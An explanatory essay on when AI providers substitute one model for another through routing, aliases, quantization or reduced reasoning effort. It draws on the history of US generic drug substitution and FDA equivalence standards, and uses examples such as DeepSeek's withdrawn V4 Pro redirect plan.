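# Disclosure rules for routing user requests between different AI models

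## Model routing and drug substitution: the background

Model routing is the practice of choosing which AI model will answer each request. A company that sells access to AI usually runs several models at once, including large ones that are slow and expensive, small ones that are fast and cheap, and older versions it has not yet retired. A customer may pick a model by name or simply open an app and type. In both cases, software called a router can choose the model that answers, and it is not always the one the customer picked or expected.

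Pharmacies have dealt with a practice similar to model routing for more than a century: a doctor prescribes one product by name and the pharmacist dispenses another. Most American states once banned this substitution, but all of them now permit it and some require it. The long debate over it produced fairly exact ideas about when two products are the same, who may refuse a switch, who gains from it and who should be told. Those ideas can help in working out what an AI company owes a customer when it switches models.

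### From the screen to the served model

Suppose a subscriber selects a model from a menu in a chat app and types a question about a lease. The app sends the question to the provider's servers, along with the earlier conversation, some account details and the name of the selected model. The model the subscriber selected is called the requested model.

The router then has to match the requested name to a running model. If the name is an alias, which the provider can point at a new version, the router looks up the current version. A pinned version stays fixed, so it needs no lookup. Depending on the service, the router may also check whether the message touches a subject that the provider handles separately, whether the requested model has spare capacity, and whether a cheaper model would probably do as well. It then sends the request to one model, called the served model, which writes the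 answer. The reply appears in the same window, often under the same product name, whichever model wrote it.

Cost, safety and availability are the main reasons providers route requests between models. A small model can answer an easy question for much less money than a large one. A provider may prefer to send a sensitive message to a model it trusts more with the subject, and users of both ChatGPT and Claude have encountered such switches. Falling back to a second model also keeps the service running when the requested one is overloaded or down.

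Much of this routing is ordinary and documented. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) surveys providers' documentation as of April 29, 2026, including services where the developer has more or less asked for routing. Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, offers a router that predicts how well each model in a chosen family would answer a prompt, picks one based on quality and cost, and reports which it picked. Microsoft's Foundry lets developers set its router to favor cost, quality or a balance of the two. Google offers a "latest" alias and, with advance notice, switches the model behind it when a new release appears.

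Other switches happen without the customer asking for them. OpenAI sells faster "Priority" processing, but if a customer's traffic rises too quickly, it may move some requests to the standard tier, bill them at the standard rate and record the tier in the response. The model stays the same. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, can change the model itself. It falls back to another model after an outage, a rate limit or a refusal on content-moderation grounds, then charges for the model that answered and names it in the response. The same kind of switch can therefore happen for availability or safety reasons, and a customer who sees only the answer cannot tell which.

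### Prescriber, pharmacist, patient

In the United States, a prescriber, usually a doctor, decides on a treatment and names a product on the prescription. A state-licensed pharmacist fills the prescription from stock. The patient takes the drug, and the patient or an insurer pays for it.

A drug usually has two main names. Anyone may use the name of the active ingredient, but the brand name is a trademark that belongs to a single company. For example, Merck sells the cholesterol drug simvastatin as Zocor. Once the patent on a drug runs out, other companies can sell the same ingredient without the brand name, and those products are called generics.

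*Ignoring Drug Trademarks* (Lietzan, 2021), a law professor's critique of the substitution laws, gives the example of Zocor. A patient with a Zocor prescription will probably leave the pharmacy with simvastatin made by another company, such as Lupin or Aurobindo. The pharmacist might not mention the switch, and the maker's name may appear only in small print on the vial. But the pharmacist is not allowed to fill that prescription with Lipitor, which also lowers cholesterol but has a different active ingredient.

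Lietzan contrasts generic drug substitution with soda sales. A restaurant may not silently pour another cola for a customer who asks for Coke, and in 1982 a federal appeals court held that signs on the wall did not make up for saying nothing. Generic drugs are unusual by that standard, though for most of the twentieth century the law applied much the same rule to drugs.

### How the states banned substitution

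Early rules on drug substitution were partly aimed at substitution without the customer's knowledge. An Illinois law of 1901 forbade pharmacists to substitute another drug "without notification to the purchaser". New York's law simply made it a misdemeanor to dispense a different article from the one ordered. In 1933 a federal code for the retail trade required both notice to the customer and the customer's consent, but it lapsed two years later, when the Supreme Court struck down the part of the statute that authorized it.

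Substitution once generally meant handing over the wrong drug. *Drug Product Selection* (Holmes, Zwirb and colleagues, 1979), a staff report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, traces how the word came to cover supplying the right drug from a different company than the one prescribed. Before the Second World War pharmacists mixed most medicines themselves, but by one industry estimate the share of prescriptions they mixed fell from 75 to 80 percent in 1939 to 10 to 20 percent in 1957. Factory-made drugs with memorable brand names took over, and other companies copied them. Some copies were honest duplicates, but others imitated the color, shape and even the packaging of the brand, and nobody could vouch for their contents. Until 1962 a company could often bring out a copy without any review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA),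 on the theory that a drug was no longer "new" once a rival's version had reached the market.

Few pharmacists would admit to passing these off, so it is hard to know how often it happened. A common estimate was that as many as a quarter of pharmacists did it, and surveys of single products found rates up to 40 percent.

Brand companies sued the copiers and the pharmacists and usually won, but the suits were slow and expensive, and a new copier soon replaced the old one. In December 1953 twelve of the companies set up the National Pharmaceutical Council to press instead for state laws barring pharmacists from changing the brand as well as the drug. The main pharmacy associations, which had condemned brand substitution as unethical in 1952, were willing allies.

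Wouters, Kanavos and McKee (2017), in *Comparing Generic Drug Markets in Europe and the United States*, count 44 states with laws against generic substitution by 1959. Holmes and colleagues, however, date many of the rules that expressly mention brands to between 1961 and 1972. They point out that older statutes often banned only "a different article", which left it unclear whether another company's version of the same drug counted. Most states had some kind of ban by the end of the 1950s, but many took longer to clearly ban changing the brand.

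The person whose agreement mattered had also changed. In 1901, Illinois required that the purchaser be told of a substitution, while a typical later brand-specific law required the prescriber's express permission and gave the patient no role.

### Why they changed their minds

Two things undid the bans. Copies became more trustworthy, and governments began paying for drugs.

In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve new drugs before sale and required makers to prove that their drugs worked. The agency later began reviewing copies too. Over the 1970s scientists got much better at measuring how much of an active ingredient reaches the bloodstream and how fast, so the FDA could compare a copy with the original instead of taking the maker's word. These changes gradually weakened the most respectable argument for the bans on substitution, which was the fear of bad copies.

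In 1965 the federal government launched Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. States that helped pay for it could not easily get cheaper drugs because of their own pharmacy laws. That same year, California began issuing prescription forms with a preprinted authorization for a cheaper equivalent. The American Pharmaceutical Association, which had condemned substitution in 1952, committed itself in 1970 to repealing the bans. Doctors were slower to change their position, and the American Medical Association was still defending the bans in the mid-1970s.

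The economic case against the bans was that doctors chose the drugs but patients paid for them. In a survey cited by Holmes and colleagues, about a third of 144 physicians had "no idea" what commonly prescribed drugs cost. Manufacturers therefore gained little from low prices and a great deal from names that doctors remembered. Holmes and colleagues found ampicillin, a common antibiotic, on sale to pharmacies for $6.00 to $18.74 per hundred capsules. One manufacturer made at least 17 chemically identical versions of its capsules of chloral hydrate, a sedative. They reached pharmacies under different names, at prices from $1.48 to $5.00 per hundred.

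In 1972, Kentucky became the first state to repeal its ban on substitution. Eighteen states followed between the start of 1977 and January 1979 alone, and by 1984 every state allowed substitution. In an FTC study, *Generic Substitution and Prescription Drug Prices*, Masson and Steiner (1985) say the new laws moved the choice of brand from the doctor to the pharmacist. The laws relied on the pharmacist's self-interest, since pharmacies typically earned more on a generic and had to compete with one another on price. Doctors in every state could still forbid a switch, and patients in almost every state could refuse one.

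In 1980 pharmacists made substitutions for only about 5.5 percent of the brand-name prescriptions that had an alternative, and in 1984 for roughly twice that share. Masson and Steiner thought this was most likely because pharmacists and patients were poorly informed and took a brand name as the doctor's firm preference, when the doctor may have written it out of habit. According to Wouters and colleagues, generics rose from around 10 percent of prescriptions in 1958 to 88 percent in 2015. Substitution laws explain only part of that increase, because doctors also began to prescribe by ingredient.

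Lietzan still thinks the states' substitution laws were a mistake. A brand name identifies a product's maker, and companies invest in quality partly because the name lets buyers credit them for it. If the law treats "Zocor" as "simvastatin from anyone", the name no longer does either. Defenders of the laws answer that the doctor who wrote "Zocor" usually meant the ingredient. Much of the dispute is about what the person placing the order meant, which is hard to tell from a prescription.

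State laws also differ in whether they require substitution. A permissive law allows the pharmacist to substitute, while a mandatory law requires it unless the doctor or the patient objects. Nine states had mandatory laws in 1979, and Wouters and colleagues put the number at 14. *Understanding patients' perspective in the use of generic antiepileptic drugs* lists Florida as mandatory and California as permissive.

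Requiring pharmacists to substitute drugs has mattered less than one might expect. In the FTC's survey, pharmacists in Pennsylvania, where substitution was mandatory, reported substituting on 9.5 percent of the prescriptions where they could. Those in Delaware and Wisconsin, where it was optional, reported 40 to 46 percent. Holmes and colleagues suspected that pharmacists resented being told to substitute. Masson and Steiner had better data, using over a million recorded prescriptions instead of pharmacists' own accounts. They found that mandatory laws did raise substitution for some drugs, though pharmacists still filled most prescriptions as written. Model routing resembles the optional arrangement, since the provider may switch models and decides how often to do so.

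### The same roles in AI

The roles in drug substitution broadly carry over to model routing. The user or developer requests a model, the provider supplies one, and the user bears the consequences. The details depend on whether the person uses a chat app directly or a product that another company has built on a provider's model.

| Role | Prescription drug | Chat app | Product built by a developer |
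|---|---|---|---|
| Places the order | Prescriber | User, by picking a model or accepting the default | Developer, by naming a model in code |
| Makes the product | Drug manufacturer | AI provider | AI provider |
| Dispenses it | Licensed pharmacist | The same AI provider | AI provider, or an intermediary such as OpenRouter |
| Bears the result | Patient | User | The developer's customers, and the developer |
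| Pays | Patient or insurer | User, on a paid plan | Developer |
| Judges equivalence | FDA, as advice to the states | AI provider | AI provider, or the developer through its own tests |

The right-hand column resembles a pharmacy more closely. A developer who has tested one model on medical summaries and named it in the code acts rather like a prescriber, and the people who read the summaries may never learn that anyone chose a model. Doctors who practiced in hospitals would agree in writing, in advance, that the hospital pharmacy could dispense whichever version of a drug it stocked, even when the prescription named another brand. Users can likewise give blanket permission for later model switches by accepting a provider's terms of service, though probably few read those terms as carefully as a doctor might read a hospital's drug list.

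The comparison with drug substitution fails in several places, most importantly because the AI provider is both manufacturer and dispenser. In the drug trade these were different businesses with opposed interests. A pharmacist who swapped a copy for a brand-name tablet took a sale from the brand company, so brand companies sent test shoppers into pharmacies, put secret tracer ingredients in their pills and took offenders to court. If a provider serves its own small model in place of its own large one, no rival loses a sale, so no rival will investigate. That leaves the user to notice the swap, and the user is badly placed to do so. Something like the old conflict of interest returns only when an intermediary, such as OpenRouter or Bedrock, serves other companies' models.

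No outside body rates AI models as equivalent, whereas the FDA has published a list of interchangeable drug products since 1980. According to the FDA's *Orange Book Preface*, the ratings are scientific advice and substitution policy is a matter for the states, but the ratings gave pharmacists a judgment independent of both the seller and the maker of the copy. A router's prediction that a cheaper model will be good enough is the seller's own estimate. It is also unclear whether these estimates are good. Schmalbach cites a 2026 benchmark, LLMRouterBench, in which several recent routers, some of them commercial, failed to beat a simple baseline reliably. Without independent ratings, routing today looks more like the drug trade of 1953 than that of 1984. The likeness is only partial, because counterfeiters in 1953 worked in secret, while a provider puts its own reputation behind every model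 it serves.

In model routing, no licensed professional stands between seller and user. Nobody needs a license to run a router, and no board hears complaints about one. Pharmacists are sellers too, and those who substituted drugs in the 1950s did so in large part because the copies cost them less. But pharmacists need a license, and a 1955 South Dakota rule treated an unauthorized change of brand as evidence of incompetence and grounds for revoking it.

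Finally, the person who orders an AI model is often the person who receives the answer. A user who picked a model from a menu knows what they picked and is usually paying for it, so the FTC staff's main reason for overriding the doctor, that the chooser did not pay, has little force in a chat app. If anything, the provider's incentive is now the concern, because on a flat monthly plan the provider saves money by serving a cheaper model while the user pays the same price. But a user may have picked a model because it was at the top of the menu, whereas a doctor who insists on a brand may have a medical reason, such as a patient's allergy to a dye in the generic.

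Comparing routing with drug substitution helps identify the questions that disclosure rules would have to settle, though it does not provide a finished set of rules. The first is what the customer ordered, which could be one exact model, whatever model the alias points to that week, or just a good answer. The rules would also have to establish what makes a second model equal to the first, and whose word on that would be accepted. Another question is who may refuse a switch, since no one obviously holds the veto that a doctor has over drug substitution, and the user may not know there is a switch to refuse. Finally, the rules would have to specify who must be told, the developer who named the model or the person reading its output.

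## What counts as substituting one model for another

A provider substitutes one model for another when it serves a model that doesn't match what the user asked for, so the same model can be a substitute for one user and not for another. Similarly, a pharmacist who dispenses Lupin's simvastatin has made a substitution if the doctor prescribed the brand name "Zocor", but not if the doctor wrote "simvastatin".

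A newer model served under an older model's name is a substitute even if it is better at everything, just as a generic drug is a substitute for the brand even when the FDA rates it equivalent. Whether the replacement is as good and whether the provider should disclose it are separate questions.

### Three kinds of order

Some customers choose a specific model, as when a developer names it in code or a user picks it from a menu. Others use an "auto" setting that lets the provider choose, as ChatGPT users did by default when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a built-in router. Many people choose only a brand, by opening ChatGPT and typing, or a level of capability, by selecting a mode labeled "fast" or "expert" without learning which model it uses.

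A provider can sell the same model in more than one of these ways. When DeepSeek (2026) released the finished version of its V4 Pro model in August 2026, developers could order it as "deepseek-v4-pro", while app users reached it through "Expert Mode". If DeepSeek later put a different but equally strong model behind both, only the app users would still be getting what they ordered.

An auto setting gives the provider discretion within limits. Amazon's Bedrock would be substituting a model if it answered with one from outside the family the developer had picked. If Microsoft sent hard prompts to the cheapest model, developers who had set its Foundry router to favor quality would not be getting the service they chose, even though they never named a model. They do, however, accept the weaknesses of every model in the pool. For example, Schmalbach notes Microsoft's warning that the smallest model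 in the pool limits how much text the router can take in at once.

The provider has the most freedom to change models when the user has asked for a brand or a level of capability. Someone who opens ChatGPT has asked for OpenAI's assistant, and OpenAI can still provide that after changing the model behind it. But if a paid plan advertises the company's most capable model, or a menu offers an "expert" mode, a weak model is not what the user asked for, whatever its name.

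Customers may select a model by name out of habit, as doctors sometimes do when they prescribe a brand-name drug, so it can be hard to know whether they wanted that particular model. The practical test is what the provider offered and the customer selected. This test will count some switches as substitutions even though the customer would not have minded them. But the alternative is to let the provider guess which customers care, and a provider that saves money on each switch has a reason to guess that few do.

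### Running the same model differently

A provider can change more than the model. The table shows whether each of six kinds of change counts as substitution for each kind of order.

| Change | Customer named a model | Customer chose "auto" | Customer ordered a brand or capability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model answers | Substitution | Only if the model is outside the offered pool or ignores the chosen setting | Only if it falls below the advertised level or comes from outside the advertised brand |
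| Same weights, lower precision | Substitution if the provider described or tested the model at higher precision | Only if the setting promised more | Only if quality falls below the advertised level |
| Less reasoning effort | Substitution if the customer set the effort or the provider stated a default | Only if the customer fixed the effort | Only if the provider sold the mode as deeper reasoning |
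| An alias moves to a new version | Not for the alias; a pinned name should never move | No | No |
| Lower service tier | Same model, but a lesser service if the customer ordered the higher tier | Same as for a named model | Only if the plan promised the higher tier |
| A retired name leads to another model | Substitution | No, if the new model fits the setting | No, if the advertised level holds |

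The least familiar of these changes is lower precision. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and a provider can round them to save memory, which engineers call quantization. Suppose the weights range from -1 to 1 and one of them is 0.4183. With 8 bits per weight, there are 256 evenly spaced values, and the nearest is about 0.4196. With 4 bits, there are only 16, and the nearest is about 0.4667. Practical methods reduce the error by scaling small groups of weights separately, but some remains. A model with 552 billion weights would fill about 1,100 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 276 at 4 bits. Light rounding usually changes the answers little, but heavy rounding can make them less accurate, more so on some tasks than on others.

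A model whose weights have been rounded to lower precision is still recognizably the same model. Some developers release their models at low precision, so there may be no full-precision original to compare with. The fairest baseline is probably the precision at which the seller tested the model. If a provider advertises scores from a 16-bit version and then serves a 4-bit version under the same name, customers have not received what the provider described. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can host them, and two hosts can sell the same model under the same name at different precisions.

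Reasoning effort is how much work a model does before it answers. More effort costs more and takes longer. OpenAI offers settings from low to "xhigh" on some models, and DeepSeek gave its V4 models three levels: low, high and max. DeepSeek ran many of its published tests at max. A developer who requests max and gets low is still using the right model weights, but isn't getting the product they ordered.

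DeepSeek's product history makes it hard to define substitution by model weights alone. In early 2025, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner" were separate models. From August 2025, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), both names led to one model, V3.1, with reasoning off for the first name and on for the second. A customer who ordered "deepseek-reasoner" but was served "deepseek-chat" would have had the same complaint in July as in September, even though only the July switch would have involved a different model.

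Service tiers are different because a lower tier normally affects the speed of the answer, not its content. When OpenAI moves a Priority request to the standard tier, the customer gets the model they ordered but slower service than they requested. Customers who let the provider choose the tier still get what they ordered, as with Anthropic's "auto" setting, which uses priority capacity when it is available and other capacity when it is not. Some providers also deliberately weaken a model's answers for safety reasons without changing its weights, effort setting or service tier.

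### Names that move

Developers usually request a model by name, but if the name is an alias, the model it refers to can change. DeepSeek used "deepseek-chat" for eleven successive versions between May 2024 and April 2026, from V2 to V4 Flash, including two released a week apart in September 2025. Developers who understood the alias got what they requested every time, though their test results from one week might not have held the next.

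When a model name is pinned to a specific version, serving any other version under that name is a substitution. Schmalbach reports that Google recommends a specific stable version for most production apps, which suits businesses that need to know their software will keep behaving as it did in testing.

An alias can look like a pinned name. In August 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview version behind "deepseek-v4-pro" with the finished one but kept the name, which seems to specify both a generation and a size. It had done the same with V4 Flash two weeks earlier, after retraining that model without changing its size or design. Developers could find this out by checking DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, which listed the dated version behind each name, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

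The same model name can also lead to different versions on different hosts. From September 10, 2026, "deepseek-v4-flash" led to the newer V4.1 Flash on DeepSeek's own service. On CloudBase, a cloud platform that also offers DeepSeek's models, it still led to the V4 Flash preview, which the company planned to remove on September 27, according to CloudBase's *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview Model* (2026).

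It is reasonable to call moving an alias a substitution when the new model falls outside the ordinary meaning of the name. "deepseek-chat" could cover almost any chat model that DeepSeek makes. "deepseek-v4-pro" can cover a retrained V4 Pro, but a smaller model from the next generation is a stretch. In September 2026 DeepSeek planned to move "deepseek-v4-pro" to such a model.

### DeepSeek's plan to redirect V4 Pro

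DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on September 10 and announced in its launch notice that it was phasing out V4 Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). It said it would send every request for "deepseek-v4-pro" to V4.1 Flash, at Flash's price, from noon Beijing time on September 14 until a future V4.1 Pro was ready. In an email to its API customers, posted on Hacker News by lionkor (2026), DeepSeek justified the change by saying that Flash had "comprehensively surpassed" V4 Pro on all key metrics, including performance, cost and speed.

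Developers whose V4 Pro requests were routed to V4.1 Flash would have paid Flash's lower prices, which removes the most obvious grievance. Providers bill by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives off-peak prices per million tokens of 13.5 yuan for output and 4.5 yuan for new input on V4 Pro, compared with 4 yuan and 1 yuan on V4.1 Flash. The switch would still have counted as substitution, because developers had requested V4 Pro by name and would have got a different model without changing their code.

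DeepSeek's own figures only partly supported the claim about quality. In August it reported that V4 Pro scored 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools such as web search. V4.1 Flash scored 36.8, or 39.1 on the text-only questions. Differences in test conditions may explain part of that gap, and Flash scored higher than V4 Pro on the coding and security tests that DeepSeek reported for both models. Still, a developer who used V4 Pro for hard questions without tools might have been worse off with Flash. An October update raised Flash's score to 42.6, or 44.0 on the text-only questions, which roughly closed the gap a month after the planned switch.

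Replacing a model can cause trouble for someone who has tested the old one, even if the new one is better. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a critical blog post, relays complaints from two developers on Hacker News. One said that people who had validated a workflow on V4 Pro would suddenly be testing it on Flash in production. The other, who develops education software, said that each new model follows safety instructions a little differently, so every change requires another round of safety review.

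On September 11, DeepSeek dropped the plan "in response to user demand" and kept V4 Pro available at its existing price. The redirection of V4 Pro never took effect, but DeepSeek left the original notice online without a correction. It did retire V4 Flash and its experimental vision version, and temporarily sent requests for both to V4.1 Flash for compatibility. These were also substitutions, but milder ones because customers stayed within the Flash line.

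DeepSeek could have retired the old names and returned an error instead of redirecting requests. *The AI Downside* calls redirection the considerate option because customers' software keeps working, and for a shop's chatbot that is surely right. A tool that summarizes medical records is a harder case, because a redirect keeps it running even if nobody read the email, whereas an error forces someone to look at the replacement before it processes patients' records.

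### A model with an undisclosed origin

In March 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user of the social network X found traces of Kimi in the product (Çelebi, 2026, *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5*), and Cursor then acknowledged the connection. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training.

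This was a failure to disclose, but on the available facts it was not a substitution, because customers who chose Composer 2 got Composer 2. Cursor sold it under Cursor's own product name, at a standard price that VentureBeat gives as $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Cursor had also changed the base model considerably. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and rewards its successes. The nearest drug comparison is the manufacturer that sold the same chloral hydrate capsules under many names. A buyer might have wanted to know where the capsules came from, but nobody had swapped them for something else.

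Serving Composer 2 would have been a substitution, however good its code, if a company had barred its programmers from using models built on Chinese ones and Cursor had agreed to that condition. It would also have been a substitution if Cursor had pinned the name of its earlier model, Composer 1.5, and quietly served the Kimi-based model under that name. Robinson's figure doesn't settle either case, because a share of computing is a poor guide to how much of a model's behavior comes from its base, and a customer with a rule about origin may not care about the proportions anyway.

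### Is the product the whole system?

A provider could object that its users ordered a product rather than a model. An AI product combines a model with instructions, search tools, safety checks and stored conversations, and companies change these parts all the time. DeepSeek described its own app this way in November 2026, saying that features such as web search, file input and voice work with the model to create the experience users know. Schmalbach wants providers to disclose more, but he accepts much of this premise. He argues that the model no longer works as the unit of explanation, because services now decide on tools, effort and fallbacks during each request.

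The objection holds for many ordinary users. If an app offers one assistant under one brand and advertises no particular model, the provider can change the underlying models as long as the service stays at the advertised level. The objection also holds for an auto setting, where routing is part of what the customer bought. It also explains why Cursor could build Composer 2 on another company's model without this counting as a substitution.

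This objection fails when the provider offers the model separately from the system. A menu of named models lets users choose between them, and that choice is pointless if the provider may ignore it. A separate price for each model is stronger evidence that the provider is selling the model itself. At the prices above, V4 Pro's output costs more than three times as much as V4.1 Flash's, and a customer who pays the difference is paying for V4 Pro in particular. The objection is weakest for developers, who often supply the instructions, tools and interface themselves and so are buying mostly the model.

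Accepting the objection that the product is the whole system also creates obligations for the provider, because cutting the reasoning effort or removing web search then changes the product even when the model stays the same. Schmalbach proposes that providers record the requested and actual model, service tier and effort for each answer, because any of them can affect the result.

Flat-rate monthly chat subscriptions fall in between. The user pays for the whole plan, which supports the provider's view, but may also pick a named model from a menu, which counts against it. The menu should decide the matter, because the user states a choice there. A general clause in the terms of service that lets the provider change models does little to alter what the menu offered, although its legal effect depends on consumer law. A provider that wants more freedom can label its menu by mode, as DeepSeek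 does with Expert Mode, but it would then have to stop using a particular model's name and test scores to sell the plan.

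## How drug regulators define equivalence

The FDA judges whether a substitute drug is equivalent to the original. It compares only products with the same active ingredient, and it relies mostly on blood samples from healthy volunteers rather than on patient outcomes.

The FDA publishes its ratings in a list known as the Orange Book, which grew out of the repeal of the state bans. States that allowed substitution generally had either a list of the drugs pharmacists could substitute or a list of the drugs they could not. In the late 1970s so many states asked the FDA for help with these lists that the agency decided to make a single list for all of them.

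### The five criteria

According to the preface to the current edition, the FDA considers two products therapeutically equivalent if they meet five criteria:

1. The FDA has approved both as safe and effective.
2. They are pharmaceutical equivalents: they contain the same amount of the same active ingredient, in the same dosage form and for the same route into the body, and they meet the applicable standards of strength, quality, purity and identity.
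3. They are bioequivalent, so the active ingredient becomes available where it acts at about the same rate and to about the same extent.
4. Both have adequate labeling.
5. Their makers follow the FDA's manufacturing rules.

The FDA expects products that meet all five criteria to have the same clinical effect and safety in patients who take them as the label directs.

The second criterion sets strict requirements for the active ingredient but few for anything else. Two equivalent tablets may differ in shape, color, flavor, preservatives, packaging and shelf life. The FDA accepts that these differences sometimes matter. For example, a patient who takes half a tablet at a time will struggle to split a generic without a groove, so the doctor may have good reason to insist on a particular product.

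Products that deliver the same drug in a different form are only "pharmaceutical alternatives". The FDA counts 200 mg tablets and 200 mg capsules of the heart drug quinidine sulfate as alternatives. It does the same for two different salts of the antibiotic tetracycline, and for an extended-release tablet and an ordinary one. The FDA does not rate alternatives as equivalent, even when it would expect them to work alike. For example, it does not rate an injectable solution as equivalent to a powder that a nurse mixes into the same solution at the same concentration.

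In August 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on these ratings, *Evaluation of Therapeutic Equivalence* (2026). Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Therapeutic equivalence* that the guidance differs little from the 2022 draft. The main addition concerns products that are not plain copies but were approved partly based on the FDA's findings about an older drug. Their makers can now request a rating if the only difference from the older drug is in certain inactive ingredients.

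### What the codes mean

Each rating is a short code whose first letter is A if the FDA considers the product equivalent to others in its group, and B if, for now, it does not. Most of the second letters stand for dosage forms, but AA means an ordinary form with no known or suspected bioequivalence problem, and AB means that the maker resolved an actual or potential problem with evidence.

The FDA often gives a drug a B code because nobody has supplied adequate evidence that it matches other versions. The drug is still approved, and the code does not mean it is bad. When new information raises a serious question about a rating, the FDA changes it to B* and takes no position until it has finished investigating. A drug with only one approved version gets no code because there is nothing to compare it with.

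Equivalence in the Orange Book always means equivalence to a particular product. Adalat CC and Procardia XL are both extended-release tablets of nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, but they are not bioequivalent. The FDA codes Adalat CC and its generics AB1, and Procardia XL and its generics AB2. A pharmacist who knew only that a tablet was "generic nifedipine" would not know which brand it could replace. Ratings can also change after approval. If the brand's maker changes the dosing interval, for instance, the FDA may downgrade the existing generics until their makers show they are still equivalent.

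The FDA's Orange Book ratings are only advice, so any obligation to follow them comes from state law. A drug may be missing from the book simply because the FDA has not evaluated it.

### The bioequivalence test

Most of the scientific work goes into the third criterion. The usual test is based on the premise that a drug's effect depends on how much of the active molecule is in the blood, as *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* (Tóthfalusi, Endrényi and Chow, 2014) explains. If two products produce nearly the same blood levels, their effects should be nearly the same too, so the generic's maker does not have to prove again that the drug works.

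A typical study enrolls 18 to 60 healthy volunteers. Half take the generic (the "test" product) first, and the other half start with the brand (the "reference"). They swap once the first drug has left their bodies, so each volunteer serves as their own comparison. The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), its current guidance for makers of generics, recommends 12 to 18 blood samples per dose for most drugs. For studies of drugs taken with food, it suggests a breakfast of two eggs fried in butter, bacon, buttered toast, hash browns and whole milk.

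From the samples, the researchers plot each volunteer's blood level over time and take two main measurements. The peak of the curve mostly reflects how fast the drug arrives, and the area under the curve shows how much arrives in total. The analysis then runs as follows for each measurement:

1. Take the logarithm of every volunteer's result on each product.
2. Subtract the reference figure from the test figure for each volunteer, and average the differences, after allowing for the order in which people took the drugs.
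3. Convert the average back from logarithms, which gives the ratio of the two products' geometric means.
4. Calculate a 90 percent confidence interval around that ratio, which is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data.
5. Check that the whole interval lies between 80 and 125 percent.

The limits of 80 and 125 percent look lopsided because they are set on a logarithmic scale, where they are equally far from zero, at about −0.223 and +0.223. If one volunteer absorbs 80 percent as much from the generic as from the brand and another absorbs 125 percent, the ordinary average is 102.5 percent, but the geometric mean is exactly 100 percent, because 0.80 times 1.25 is 1.

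Suppose a generic's area under the curve is estimated at 95 percent of the brand's, with an interval of 88 to 103 percent. The whole interval is within the limits, so the generic passes on that measurement. A second generic, estimated at 110 percent with an interval of 97 to 127 percent, fails. Its estimate is within the limits, but the top of its interval is not, so the data don't rule out a true ratio above 125 percent.

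The burden of proof therefore falls on the company that wants to sell the copy. A small, sloppy study produces a wide interval and fails, whereas in an ordinary test for a difference it would often find nothing, which a seller could present as good news. But with four times as many volunteers and the same estimate of 110 percent, the second generic's interval would shrink to roughly 103 to 118 percent. It would then pass, even though the study would have shown a real difference from the brand. "Equivalent" means that any difference is small enough to accept, and the cutoff is a judgment. The FDA's draft guidance *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) describes the 80 to 125 percent range as generally resting on clinical judgment about which products to keep off the market.

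Other rules make it harder to pass by luck. Applicants must submit every bioequivalence study they ran on the same formulation, including those that failed, and explain why they failed. They may not drop a volunteer's results just because they look odd.

### The 45 percent mistake

The limits of 80 and 125 percent mean that a generic's ratio to its brand can be at most 20 percent below the brand or 25 percent above it. People sometimes subtract 80 from 125 and mistakenly conclude that the two may differ by 45 percent. The whole confidence interval must also fall within the limits, so a generic whose true ratio was exactly 80 or 125 percent would have at most about a 5 percent chance of passing.

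Actual differences are much smaller. *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics* (Sarpatwari, Choudhry and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. The generics differed from the brand-name drugs by an average of 4.4 percent in peak level and 3.6 percent in total absorption, and 98 percent of the differences were under 10 percent.

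The worry is better founded for switches between two generics. Each maker compares its product only with the reference, yet the FDA treats all products that share an AB code under one heading as equivalent to one another. If one generic delivers 95 percent of the brand's level and another delivers 105 percent, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets about 10 percent more drug. The standard test does not measure this gap, though it will usually be small because most generics are close to their brands.

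### Averages and individuals

The standard test establishes average bioequivalence, so individual patients may still respond differently to the two products. For example, half of all people might absorb 130 percent as much from a generic as from the brand, and the other half about 77 percent. The geometric mean would be 100 percent. With 36 volunteers, and ignoring other sources of variation, the confidence interval would be roughly 93 to 108 percent. The generic would pass easily, even though no volunteer absorbed the same amount from both products.

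Tóthfalusi and colleagues raise this problem and two others. The test of averages does not account for whether one product is less consistent than the other from dose to dose, and it uses the same limits for every drug, however sensitive patients are to small changes.

In 1990 Anderson and Hauck proposed distinguishing prescribability from switchability. Prescribability means that approved versions of a drug work similarly across the population, so a patient who has never taken it can start on any of them. A patient who is already doing well on one version needs switchability, which means the next version will work the same way in their own body. Testing for it requires "individual bioequivalence" studies, in which volunteers take each product at least twice so that researchers can tell a real personal difference from day-to-day variation. Tóthfalusi and colleagues describe some European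 reimbursement policies for biological drugs that followed the same distinction, requiring new patients to start on the cheaper copy while existing patients kept the brand.

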